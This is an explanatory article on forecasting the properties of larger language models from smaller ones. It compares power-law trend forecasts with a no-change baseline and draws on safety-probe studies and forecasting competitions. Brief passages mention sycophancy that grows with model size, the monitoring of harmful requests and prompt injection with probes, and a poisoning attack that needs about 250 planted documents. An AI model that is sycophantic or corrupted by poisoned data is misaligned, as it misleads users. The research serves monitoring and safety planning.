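# Forecasting the internal properties of larger AI models from smaller ones, compared with assuming no change

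## What is being forecast, and what does a no-change forecast say?

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment in a text. Developers often train one design in several sizes. Researchers who study how these models work internally or how safely they behave tend to take measurements on the small ones, because those experiments need less computing power. They then have to guess what the same measurement would give on a larger model. They can fit a curve to the small models' results and extend it, or they can assume that the larger model will match the largest one already measured. Assuming no change requires no statistics, so it is a useful minimum standard that a fitted curve should beat to justify the extra work.

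### Parameters, activations and size ladders

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A 70M model has 70 million of them and a 12B model has 12 billion. Activations are the numbers a model computes afresh for each text. Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass along a list of activations for each token (a word or word fragment). *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of transformers. The smallest has 6 layers and 512 entries in each list, so each token yields about 3,000 of these activations. The largest has 36 layers and 5,120 entries, which gives about 184,000 per token.

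A size ladder is a set of models of increasing size, called rungs, trained by much the same recipe. Pythia is a size ladder with eight rungs, from 70M to 12B parameters. All eight were trained on the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, so a difference between two rungs cannot come from the training text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family has seven openly available rungs, from 0.5B to 72B parameters. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 18 trillion tokens of training data.

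The rungs are unevenly spaced. In Qwen2.5, each model is two to three times the size of the one below, while Pythia has one step of 1.4 times (1B to 1.4B) and another of 2.6 times (160M to 410M). The horizon of a forecast, meaning how far it reaches beyond the largest measured model, should therefore be stated as a ratio of sizes as well as a number of rungs. A larger model is also not always larger in every dimension. Pythia's 1B model has 16 layers, while its 410M model has 24.

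A model's size can be counted with or without its embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and lists of numbers. Embeddings hold a large share of a small model's parameters, and Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out for most analyses. Without them, the 70M model has only 19 million parameters, and the largest model is about 600 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 170 times when calculated from the models' names. The slope of a fitted curve therefore depends on which count is used.

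### What researchers measure on each rung

The forecasts cover three kinds of properties: how easily a concept can be read from the model's activations, how the model is organised internally, and its safety-relevant behaviour.

Readability is the most direct of these to measure. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's activations without changing the model. For a truth probe, the researcher runs true and false statements through the model, stores the activations and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. The standard score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) instead use probe error, which is 1 − AUROC, so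 a perfect probe scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. They chose it because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so each further gain looks smaller as the probe improves, and a steady trend can look as if it is levelling off.

A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it or where it came from. To find that out, researchers study internal organisation, which includes features, geometry and circuits.

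A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept, and geometry is the arrangement of these directions relative to one another. On a common hypothesis, models pack in more features than they have entries in the list, by using directions that are almost but not quite at right angles. Any one activation then takes part in many features, and looking at activations singly is not much help. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to pull the features apart. It rewrites the list of activations x as

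x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active on the token at hand, b is a constant and F is the size of the dictionary. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so nearly all the f's are zero at any moment. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On an average token fewer than 300 were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The share of variance that an autoencoder recovers is the sort of number a researcher could track up a ladder.

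A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one identifiable task, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a sparse part of the network that recovers much of the full model's performance on the task. One automated method for finding circuits replaces a component's activation with the one it would have had on a different input and measures how much the model's output changes. It then deletes the connections that made the least difference, and repeats. A forecaster might want to predict what share of the connections survives this pruning in a larger model.

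That share is less reliable than it looks. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models between 70M and 1.4B, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. Circuits from the same model had different connections, even across repeated runs with tokens of the same frequency, but they did the same job and were largely interchangeable. Some of the variation between model sizes may therefore come from the extraction method, and a curve fitted to single circuits will reflect that variation too. Other measures of organisation depend on the model's design. For instance, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extrapolates several properties to an 8B model, including how much its outputs draw on concepts that the design makes explicit.

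Any number in this group must also mean the same thing in both models. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Qwen2.5-14B has 48, so "the concept is clearest at layer 20" does not carry over from one to the other. If the position is instead given as a fraction of depth, here about 70% of the way up, one can check whether it stays the same in the larger model.

Safety-relevant behaviour is what the model does, not what a researcher can find inside it. A standard example is sycophancy, which means siding with a user over the truth. Researchers might measure it as the share of conversations in which the model agrees with a user's false claim. Wu and Wei cite earlier studies in which sycophancy grew with model size.

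A property's readability, meaning how well a probe can detect it from a model's activations, differs from how often the model shows it in its behaviour, though the same words are used for both. Wu and Wei train probes to spot sycophantic exchanges from the activations, and a probe could do this very well on a model that is rarely sycophantic. In discussing the deception features they found, Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A forecast for one of these doesn't cover the others. A trend may hold for readability but not for behaviour, particularly since developers deliberately train models to change how they behave.

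### Power laws and the two forecasts

The curve that researchers most often fit is a power law,

y = A · N^(−α)

where N is the size of the model, y is the quantity, A is the value at N = 1 and α sets how fast y falls. Multiplying N by some factor always multiplies y by the same amount, wherever on the ladder one starts. On ordinary axes the curve drops steeply and then flattens. Taking logarithms gives log y = log A − α · log N, so with both axes logarithmic the points lie on a straight line with slope −α.

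In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, followed a power law across the first six Pythia models they plotted. The exponent was about 0.083, so each doubling of size cut the loss by 5% to 6%. The seventh model did not fit, and they left it out when they measured the exponent. A forecast based on the first six would have missed the seventh's loss, even though the power law fit those six well.

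Researchers call this kind of fitted formula a scaling law. It can include variables other than model size. For example, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) predicts loss from the numbers of parameters and training tokens together.

Now suppose a researcher has measured k models, with sizes N₁ < N₂ < … < N_k and values y₁, y₂, …, y_k, and wants the value ŷ for a larger size N. The two forecasts are

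no change: ŷ(N) = y_k

trend: ŷ(N) = f(N), with f a curve fitted to all or some of the k points

For a power law, f(N) = A · N^(−α), where A and α are fitted. To score the forecasts, the researcher measures the property in a held-out model, a larger model not used in the fit.

The no-change forecast comes from the study of time series, where it is also called "persistence" or the "naive forecast". Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes, writes it as Ŷₜ = Yₜ₋₁, meaning that the next value is forecast to equal the last one. The forecast is the same for every later step, so on a chart it is a horizontal line starting at the last observation. The notes recommend it as a benchmark for more complicated models. They also warn that computer-generated series of purely random steps, with no underlying direction, often show what looks like a significant trend, which is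 especially relevant when the data cover five or eight model sizes.

Forecasting across model sizes differs from forecasting a time series such as an exchange rate. There are often good reasons to expect larger models to do better, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect the euro to rise against the dollar tomorrow. A no-change forecast is therefore deliberately pessimistic for something like loss. Choshen and colleagues treat it that way when they test two versions, one that uses the value of the best small model and one that uses the value of the small model with the most training computation. No change is a more natural starting point for the share of connections in a circuit or the angle between two features, because "best" has no obvious meaning for these properties and there may be no theoretical reason to expect them to rise or fall with size.

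In an invented example, a probe for harmful requests has an error of 0.200 on a 1B model, 0.160 on a 4B model and 0.128 on a 16B model, and we want to forecast its error on a 64B model. Each fourfold increase in size has multiplied the error by 0.8, so a power law with A = 0.200 and α = 0.161 fits the three points exactly and gives 0.128 × 0.8 = 0.102 for the 64B model. Another method is to plot the error against the logarithm of size and extend a straight line through the last two points. The error fell by 0.032 between those points, so the line gives 0.128 − 0.032 = 0.096. The no-change forecast is 0.128, the error on the 16B model.

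| Forecast for 64B (invented data) | Predicted error | Miss if the true error is 0.105 | Miss if the true error is 0.130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.102 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Straight line in log size | 0.096 | 0.009 | 0.034 |
| No change | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

If the true value turns out to be 0.105, the power law is much more accurate than the no-change forecast. If it is 0.130, because the improvement has stopped, no change is more accurate by about as much. The power law fits the first three models perfectly in both cases, so that fit can't show which outcome to expect. It also can't show which curve to use. A straight line fitted to all three points, instead of just the last two, would have given 0.091. The no-change forecast is appealing as a yardstick partly because it involves no such choices, so nobody can tune it after the fact.

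### Planning before the larger model exists

Training a single large model can cost millions of dollars, according to *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, an article from MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, and developers use scaling laws to avoid training every candidate in full. Forecasts of loss therefore help developers decide what to train, while forecasts of internal properties and behaviour more often help them decide what must be ready by the time training ends.

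The clearest case is monitoring, where developers use probes to check a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content in real time. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. But it works only on the model it was trained for, so each new model needs a new probe. Wu and Wei point out that the developer doesn't know beforehand how good that probe will be or how many labelled examples it will need. Their experiments used anywhere from 32 labelled examples to a million.

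Suppose the team with the invented probe will rely on it alone only if its error is below 0.11. They would go ahead if they used the power law's forecast of 0.102, but would pay for a second monitor or look for a better probe if they used the no-change figure of 0.128. If they trust the power law and the error turns out to be 0.130, they launch with a monitor that misranks 13 in 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, having planned for 10. If they assume no change and the error turns out to be 0.105, they may buy a second monitor they did not need. These mistakes are not equally bad, so a cautious team might reasonably plan on the no-change figure even when the power law is the better forecast on average.

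Safety arguments raise the same problem with higher stakes. In an August 2026 statement, which appears in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training stage that works by trial and reward, would stay on hold. The company was using smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Such evidence bears on the large run only through a forecast. A developer who finds that the small models behave well and concludes that the large one will too has made a no-change forecast, even if nobody wrote it down as one.

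## How are the two forecasts compared, and when should each win?

Testing on one held-out model isn't enough to show which forecast is better, because either can come close by luck. Researchers therefore make many forecasts, for different properties or model families, and combine the results into a score. Several scores are common, and they can rank the methods differently on the same forecasts.

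### Scores for a set of forecasts

The table gives invented results for three probes on one held-out model. The harmful-request probe, from the earlier example, has a true error of 0.105. "Miss" means the distance between a forecast and the probe's true error.

| Probe (invented data) | No-change forecast | Trend forecast | True value | No-change miss | Trend miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
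| Truth | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Prompt injection | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average miss:

MAE = (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + |y₂ − ŷ₂| + … + |yₙ − ŷₙ|) / n

The mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.065 / 3 = 0.022 for the no-change forecast and 0.020 / 3 = 0.007 for the trend forecast. The ratio of the trend's MAE to the no-change MAE is 0.31. Skill is one minus this ratio, or 0.69, which means the trend forecast's error was 69% lower.

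Theil's U, which *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* dates to 1966, is a similar ratio. Its usual form uses squared misses:

U = √(sum of squared trend misses / sum of squared no-change misses)

Here the ratio is √(0.000158 / 0.002133) = 0.27, and a value below 1 means the trend did better. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, sometimes too much. In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) cite a re-examination of a forecasting competition with 1,001 series, where five of the series dominated the ranking by squared error.

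Both ratios add up the misses before dividing. Dividing first, probe by probe, and then averaging the ratios can give contradictory results. The trend's miss is 0.13, 0.25 and 3.5 times the no-change miss on the three probes, an average of 1.29, which makes the trend look 29% worse. Dividing the no-change miss by the trend's miss instead gives an average of 3.98, which makes no change look about four times as bad as the trend. A geometric mean (multiply the three ratios and take the cube root) removes the contradiction, because it gives 0.49 for the first set of ratios and the inverse of 0.49 for the second. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) cites earlier work that recommends the geometric mean partly for this reason. It still can't be computed when a no-change miss is zero.

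Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to avoid such divisions. It compares each miss with the average step in the data already measured:

scaled miss = |y − ŷ| / average of |y₂ − y₁|, |y₃ − y₂|, …, |y_k − y_(k−1)|

The MASE is the average of these scaled misses. The harmful-request probe had errors of 0.200, 0.160 and 0.128 on the three smaller models, so its steps were 0.040 and 0.032, which average 0.036. The scaled miss is 0.003 / 0.036 = 0.08 for the trend and 0.64 for no change. The denominator is zero only if the measured value is the same on every smaller model. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, says that the MASE, unlike various other scores, suits the standard statistical tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate.

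A MASE below 1 on a size ladder does not show that a forecast beat no change. In the example, no change itself scored 0.64 because the steps shrink as the models grow. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that at long horizons the score can instead rise far above 1, because its denominator contains only one-step changes. Skill compares the two forecasts on the same held-out models, so it shows more directly whether the forecast beat no change.

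Other scores count forecasts. With a tolerance of 0.02, the trend forecast is close enough on all three probes and the no-change forecast on one. The head-to-head win rate is the share of forecasts on which the trend came closer, here two of three. Hyndman and Koehler leave win rates out of their comparison because win rates don't show how large the misses are. A method can be slightly better on every series except one, drastically worse on that one, and still have the higher win rate.

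### Absolute and relative misses

The MAE counts a miss of 0.007 the same whether the true probe error is 0.260 or 0.010. A relative miss is the miss divided by the true value. Relative misses on the three probes average 19% for the no-change forecast (22%, 15% and 20%) and 26% for the trend forecast (3%, 4% and 70%), so the no-change forecast is now better. A tolerance of 25% also reverses the earlier count, because the no-change forecast is within it on all three probes and the trend forecast on only two. The win rate stays the same because both misses on each probe are divided by the same number.

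Whether to use the absolute or the relative miss depends on what the forecast is for. If every misranked pair of requests does about the same harm, the absolute miss is a reasonable measure of that harm. For a very accurate probe, the relative miss may matter more. A team that expects 3 misranked pairs in 1,000 and gets 10 has more than three times the mistakes it planned for, even though the absolute miss is only 0.007.

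Wu and Wei scored 72 real forecasts of probe error, each for the next larger model, on whether they came within 0.02 of the measured error (the absolute score) and whether they came within 25% of it (the relative score). Their power law scored 72% on both. A straight line of probe error against the logarithm of size, fitted to all the smaller models, scored 46% on the absolute score and 18% on the relative one. Assuming no change fell between the two on the relative score, at 49%. Its median relative miss was 26%, just outside the 25% tolerance, so a slightly looser one would have raised its score.

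### The break-even point

To work out how strong a trend must be before fitting it beats assuming no change, suppose we have a ladder of k models, each larger than the last by the same factor. The property changes by the same amount b from each model to the next, and each measurement adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ. If the property is the logarithm of probe error, this straight-line trend means that probe error follows a power law in model size.

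One rung ahead, no change misses the real step b. It also suffers from the noise in two measurements, those of the largest measured model and the held-out model. Its expected squared miss is

b² + 2σ²

A least-squares line (the line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points) does not miss the step on average, but noise in the k measurements tilts and shifts it. The textbook formula for the expected squared miss is σ²(1 + 1/k + d²/S). Here d is the distance from the middle of the ladder to the new rung, (k + 1)/2, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the measured rungs from the middle, k(k² − 1)/12. Substituting these gives

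σ² · (1 + 2(2k + 1) / (k(k − 1)))

The two are equal when

b² = σ² · (2(2k + 1) / (k(k − 1)) − 1)

| Rungs measured | Line's expected squared miss, one rung ahead | Line wins one rung ahead if \|b\| exceeds | Line wins two rungs ahead if \|b\| exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00σ² | 2.00σ | 1.73σ |
| 3 | 3.33σ² | 1.15σ | 0.98σ |
| 4 | 2.50σ² | 0.71σ | 0.65σ |
| 5 | 2.10σ² | 0.32σ | 0.45σ |
| 6 | 1.87σ² | always wins | 0.28σ |

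With two rungs, the line beats the no-change forecast only if the step is more than twice as large as the noise. With six, it wins one rung ahead even when there is no trend (b = 0), because it uses six noisy measurements and the no-change forecast uses only one. In that case, though, the plain average of the six values would do better than either, with an expected squared miss of 1.17σ².

The truth probe that Wu and Wei trained on the seven Qwen2.5 models gives a rough idea of where real ladders fall. Their fitted slope implies that the natural logarithm of the probe's error fell by about 0.18 per rung on average. The scatter around the line was about 0.11, so b is about 1.7σ. According to the table, assuming no change should do better with two rungs, and the fitted line should do better with three or more. This is approximate because the Qwen2.5 models are unevenly spaced. The scatter also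 includes real differences between models, which retraining the same probe can't average away.

Short, noisy data series favour the no-change forecast in other fields too. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2026), in *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity*, note that more complex forecasting models tend to fit the noise in such data unless outside information constrains them. Each of their university enrolment series had 19 annual values, more than twice the number of model sizes in Pythia.

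### Longer horizons

All of this assumes that the true trend is a straight line. If it is, forecasting further ahead generally favors the line when few rungs have been measured. At h rungs ahead, the no-change forecast leaves out h steps of the trend, so its expected squared error is h²b² + 2σ². With three rungs measured, the break-even slope falls from 1.15σ one rung ahead to 0.98σ two rungs ahead, and approaches 0.71σ at very long horizons. With five or six rungs, it first rises because errors in the line's estimated slope matter more, but it stays below 0.5σ.

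Wu and Wei's results fit this pattern. They used the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models to forecast the error for the four larger ones, in 11 combinations of probe and task. For the 7B model, the power-law and no-change forecasts were each within 0.02 of the measured error in 64% of the combinations. For the 72B model, the power-law forecast was within 0.02 in 73% of them and the no-change forecast in 18%.

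If the property instead stops changing after the largest measured rung, the no-change forecast does better. Its expected squared miss is 2σ² at any distance, while the line's is h²b² larger than it would be if the trend had continued. With three measured rungs and a slope of 2σ per rung, the line's expected squared miss is 7.3σ² one rung ahead and 45σ² three rungs ahead.

Even when a power law is the right shape, its constants are uncertain. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that uncertainty about the exponent widens the range of plausible forecasts in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the measured models. The range widens further if the researcher must also estimate a floor, a level below which the quantity never falls. The curve that fits the harmful-request probe's three measured errors has a floor of zero. If the middle error had been 0.155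 instead of 0.160, a curve with a floor of 0.088 would fit all three points exactly. The forecast one rung ahead would change from 0.102 to 0.112, and the forecast two rungs ahead from 0.082 to 0.102.

### When no change is the best possible forecast

In the break-even calculation, a chance deviation affects one rung and is gone at the next. In a random walk it stays. Each value is the previous one plus a random step:

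y_(k+1) = y_k + ε

If the steps of a random walk average zero, the walk has no drift. The last value then contains everything useful for predicting the next, so "no change" is the best possible forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues note that any method that appears to beat this forecast on such data has done so by chance.

A random walk with drift has steps that average some amount μ instead of zero. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies this way, using the logarithm of cost. They forecast by taking the latest value and adding the average past step for each year ahead. Suppose the random part of a step has standard deviation K, and the forecaster has seen m past steps. The expected squared miss τ steps ahead is then

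K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new random steps and the second from misjudging the drift. (Farmer and Lafond's full formula has a further factor because K must also be estimated.) The no-change forecast has an expected squared error of K²τ + μ²τ². Adding the drift therefore lowers the expected squared error only if |μ| is greater than K/√m, whatever the horizon. Three rungs give two steps (m = 2), so the size of the drift must exceed 0.71K. Nau warns in *Notes on the random walk model* that a drift much smaller than the typical step is very hard to estimate from any finite history.

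It is not obvious that a property should ever follow a random walk up a size ladder. Developers often train each model from scratch, so a chance deviation in the 7B model does not carry over to the 14B model. When there is a trend, a fixed line plus noise seems a more natural description. But when the property has no consistent direction (b is zero), assuming no change still beats a fitted line on ladders of five rungs or fewer, much as it would under a random walk.

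### Damped trends and averages

A forecaster does not have to choose one extreme. Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend, from 1985, lets the forecast keep moving in the direction of the trend by smaller and smaller steps. Applied to a ladder, with b̂ as the estimated step per rung, a simple version is

ŷ = y_k + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) · b̂

where φ lies between 0 and 1. Setting φ to 1 continues the trend in full, and setting it to 0 gives no change. For the harmful-request probe, damping the logarithm of the error with φ = 0.5 gives forecasts of 0.114 for the 64B model and 0.108 for a 256B model, and the forecast never falls below 0.102. The undamped power law heads for zero.

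φ is hard to choose because three or five rungs give very little information about how quickly a trend will fade. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with a different parameter, which described how strongly successive changes in cost were related. They used one value for all 53 technologies because each series was too short to estimate it separately. A researcher with many ladders could likewise choose one φ for all of them, or fix it in advance.

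Averaging the two forecasts is even simpler, because equal weights need no estimation. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews more than 50 years of research on combining forecasts, much of it about how to weight them. In the example, the average of 0.102 and 0.128 is 0.115, which misses by 0.010 if the true error is 0.105 and by 0.015 if it is 0.130. The larger of these misses is smaller than the power law's larger miss (0.028, if the true error is 0.130) and no change's (0.023, if the true error is 0.105).

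With two rungs, the forecasts break even when b is 2σ, and each has an expected squared miss of 6σ². Averaging them reduces this by a quarter, to 4.5σ², of which σ² comes from missing half the step and 3.5σ² from noise. An average is therefore a sensible default, at least for short horizons, when a researcher can't tell which side of the break-even point a ladder is on.

### What stays unchanged depends on the units

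The no-change forecast requires no curve-fitting, but the forecaster must choose what to hold constant. Suppose an attacker needs 250 planted documents to corrupt a model, whether it was trained on 10 million documents or 100 million. Researchers have reported roughly this pattern for poisoned training data. The count is the same for both models, but the share of the training data has fallen from 0.0025% to 0.00025%. For a model trained on a billion documents, the forecast is 250 planted documents if the count stays constant and 2,500 if the share does.

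A power law fitted to the same two points forecasts 250 for the larger model whether it is fitted to the count, which is flat, or to the share, which falls tenfold per rung. The count and the share give the same forecast whenever the training data grow as a power of model size. With other changes of units, the trend forecast is the sensitive one. Assuming no change gives the same forecast whether the researcher records AUROC, probe error or the logarithm of probe error, but fitting a straight line does not, which is why the invented probe had trend forecasts of 0.096 and 0.102.

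Farmer and Lafond call the search for invariant units a ubiquitous problem in forecasting technology. Electricity has a fairly good unit, dollars per kilowatt-hour, but the price of a television set is hard to compare over time because sets have changed so much. The number of connections in a model's circuit and their share of all the model's connections have the same problem. A researcher who picks the unit after seeing the held-out model can make the no-change forecast look better or worse, so researchers should choose it beforehand.

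### Forecasts that are not independent

Wu and Wei's 72 forecasts amount to fewer than 72 independent tests. For Qwen2.5, they fitted the three smallest models and forecast the fourth, then fitted four and forecast the fifth, and so on up to the seventh. Each fit contains all the data from the one before, so an unusual result for the 7B model is first the true value used to score one forecast, then enters the next fit and also becomes the next no-change forecast. Farmer and Lafond had a related problem because their forecasts used overlapping stretches of years. They simulated many copies of their data and forecast those in the same way to see how much the results varied by chance.

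Wu and Wei instead computed the interval by resampling. They grouped the forecasts into 36 settings, each a combination of probe type, task and model family. They then drew 36 settings at random, allowing repeats, kept all the forecasts from each setting drawn, and recalculated the result. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual forecasts would treat the nested fits as separate evidence, which can make the interval too narrow.

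The power law beat the no-change forecast by 24 percentage points on the relative score, with an interval from 8 to 39. It did better in 49 of the 72 forecasts, or 68%, with an interval from 58% to 78%. The precaution made little difference to the win rate's interval, since the usual formula for independent forecasts gives about 57% to 79%.

Resampling by setting leaves some dependence between settings. Each family's 12 settings use the same models, and the 72 forecasts cover only six held-out models, four of them from Qwen2.5. The tasks also overlap, because the jailbreak and prompt-injection data reuse the harmful requests from another task. The intervals are a fair guide to how the comparison might vary with other tasks and probes on these three families. Estimating how it would vary across families would require resampling whole families, and three are too few for that.

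## When have simple baselines won in forecasting competitions?

Forecasters in business and economics have compared fitted models with no-change forecasts for more than forty years, on far more data than any family of differently sized AI models offers. The best-known evidence comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. In most of them, the organisers publish the early part of many time series, hold back the end and score entrants' predictions of it. Simple methods have often done well, but the no-change forecast has seldom been among those that did.

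| Competition | What entrants forecast | Entrants | Result against simple benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 series, many of them economic | 15 | Best method missed by 13.0% on average, naive forecast by 15.5% |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 series from six fields | 49 | 1 of 6 pure machine-learning entries beat the naive forecast; none beat an average of three simple methods |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 series of Walmart sales | 5,507 teams | 48.4% beat the naive forecast; 7.5% beat exponential smoothing |
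| M6 (2022–23) | Returns on 100 stocks and funds | 163 teams | 23.3% beat a forecast of equal chances |

### From M3 to M6

*The M3-competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reported results by method, not as a share of entrants. Its naive benchmark repeated the last value, after adjusting for the time of year. The most accurate method on average was Theta, which was new and simple. Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that a Theta forecast amounts to a smoothed recent level plus half the slope of a straight line fitted to the series. Its forecasts were therefore about halfway between no change and a full trend, much like a one-step-ahead forecast from a damped trend with φ = 0.5.

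M4 was much larger. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*, compared 61 methods, of which 49 were entries and the rest were benchmarks. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) counts eight entries that used machine learning, six of them without any traditional statistics. All six did poorly. According to University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*, only one was more accurate than the naive forecast, and none beat the average of three versions of exponential smoothing. (Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones.)

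The top two entries in M4 both combined machine learning with older statistical methods. The winner joined exponential smoothing to a neural network trained across many series, and its percentage error was 9.4% lower than that of the three-method average. The runner-up used machine learning to weight several standard statistical forecasts. *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' initial report, found that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations.

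The M5 competition is the strongest case for complex methods. In *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), teams forecast 28 days of sales at ten Walmart stores, from single products in single stores up to the total. They had more than five years of daily sales data, plus prices, holidays and other events. The top 50 teams all beat exponential smoothing by more than 14%, and the winner, an undergraduate, beat it by 22.4%. The student trained 220 models on sales pooled by store, product category or department. Each model added up the outputs of a set of small decision trees, and the final forecast for each series was the unweighted average of six models. Nearly all the leading teams whose methods are known used the same kind of model, and essentially all 50 trained on many series at once (cross-learning).

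More than half of the 5,507 teams in the M5 competition failed to beat the naive forecast, even though it was a very weak benchmark. Its error was 1.752 on the competition's scale, more than three times the winner's 0.520. The last day before the forecast period was a Sunday, so the naive forecast repeated that day's sales for four weeks. Repeating the previous week's sales day by day cut the error to 0.847, and only 35.8% of teams beat that. The simplest version of exponential smoothing also forecasts a constant value, but it uses an average of past days instead of the last day alone. Its error was 0.969, 45% lower than the naive forecast's. A no-change forecast across model sizes has the same weakness as the naive forecast, because it relies entirely on one model, which may be unusual.

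The share of entrants that beat a benchmark also depends on who enters. Most M5 teams made only one submission, and some may have put little work into it. The share is useful for estimating how often an ordinary attempt succeeds, but the gap between the best methods and the benchmark is better evidence of what forecasting can achieve.

In M6, even the best teams found the benchmark hard to beat. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, asked for the probability that each of 50 stocks and 50 funds would land in the top fifth of returns over the next four weeks, the second fifth, and so on. The benchmark gave every fifth a 20% chance. This is similar to a no-change forecast, since it assumes that the past contains nothing useful about which assets will do better. Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the benchmark over the whole year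 and only three beat it in all 12 months. Another 25 submitted the benchmark itself, so 28% of the teams that tried something else beat it over the year.

Eleven teams beat the benchmarks for both forecasting and investing, but none improved on the equal-chances forecast by more than 2.2%. No single approach dominated among the top fifth of forecasters, where 14 teams used machine learning and 12 used time-series statistics. Even the 38 successful teams were overconfident. When they gave an outcome a probability well above 30%, it happened less often than they had said. Averaging forecasts across teams corrected some of this overconfidence, and the average beat the benchmark even when Makridakis and colleagues included the worst teams.

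### Exchange rates

The best-known win for the no-change forecast also comes from financial markets. In *Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three economic models and several statistical ones on the dollar's exchange rate against the pound, the mark, the yen and a basket of currencies. They fitted each model to the data up to a given month, forecast up to a year ahead, then added a month of data and repeated the process. No model reliably beat a random walk, which forecasts no change. The economic models failed even though Meese and Rogoff used the actual later values of variables such as income and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

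The result has held up fairly well, with exceptions. Mark (1995) reported that economic models could predict some exchange rates over three or four years, but other economists then disputed how robust that finding was. Rossi's review *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013) concluded that success depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period, the model and how forecasts are scored. The more successful models tended to be linear, with few estimated parameters. The random walk without drift was the hardest benchmark to beat, so even adding the average past change usually did not help.

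Engel and West (2005) showed that even a correct economic model of exchange rates can fail to beat a no-change forecast, because a currency's price can behave almost like a random walk if it reflects what traders expect far into the future. Traders who foresee a rise buy now, so the rise happens now. The same mechanism probably explains much of the M6 result. It doesn't apply to a series of AI models of increasing size, because nobody can trade on an expected fall in probe error and so make it happen in a smaller model.

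### Green and Armstrong's review

Green and Armstrong (2015) make the broadest claim for simplicity in *Simple versus complex forecasting*. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers, and the balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that reported numbers, complex methods had 27% more error on average.

This striking result is little help in deciding whether to fit a trend to a size ladder. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can easily understand it, and a straight line through five points meets that standard as well as a no-change forecast does. The review does give reason to be suspicious of a curve with four or five parameters, and perhaps of a neural network that forecasts other neural networks.

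The 27% is also open to doubt, because it averages over papers that used different data, benchmarks and error measures. Some of those papers appeared in the journal issue that the review introduced. Comparisons within one paper often share data, so they are not independent. The review also predates M4, which a hybrid method won, and M5, where the leading methods pooled thousands of series in a way that few earlier studies could. A reasonable reading is that complexity usually reduced accuracy when a forecaster had one series and little other information, which is a narrower claim than Green and Armstrong made.

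### What decides whether simple methods win

Noise is the easiest condition to see in the data, because M5 scored the same teams on the same sales at different levels of detail. The top 50 teams had on average 40% less error than exponential smoothing for total sales, but only about 3% less for individual products. Random variation in the sales of one product mostly cancels out in the total, leaving the weekly pattern and the trend for a model to learn. The methods were equally sophisticated at both levels, so the difference came from how much of the variation was predictable.

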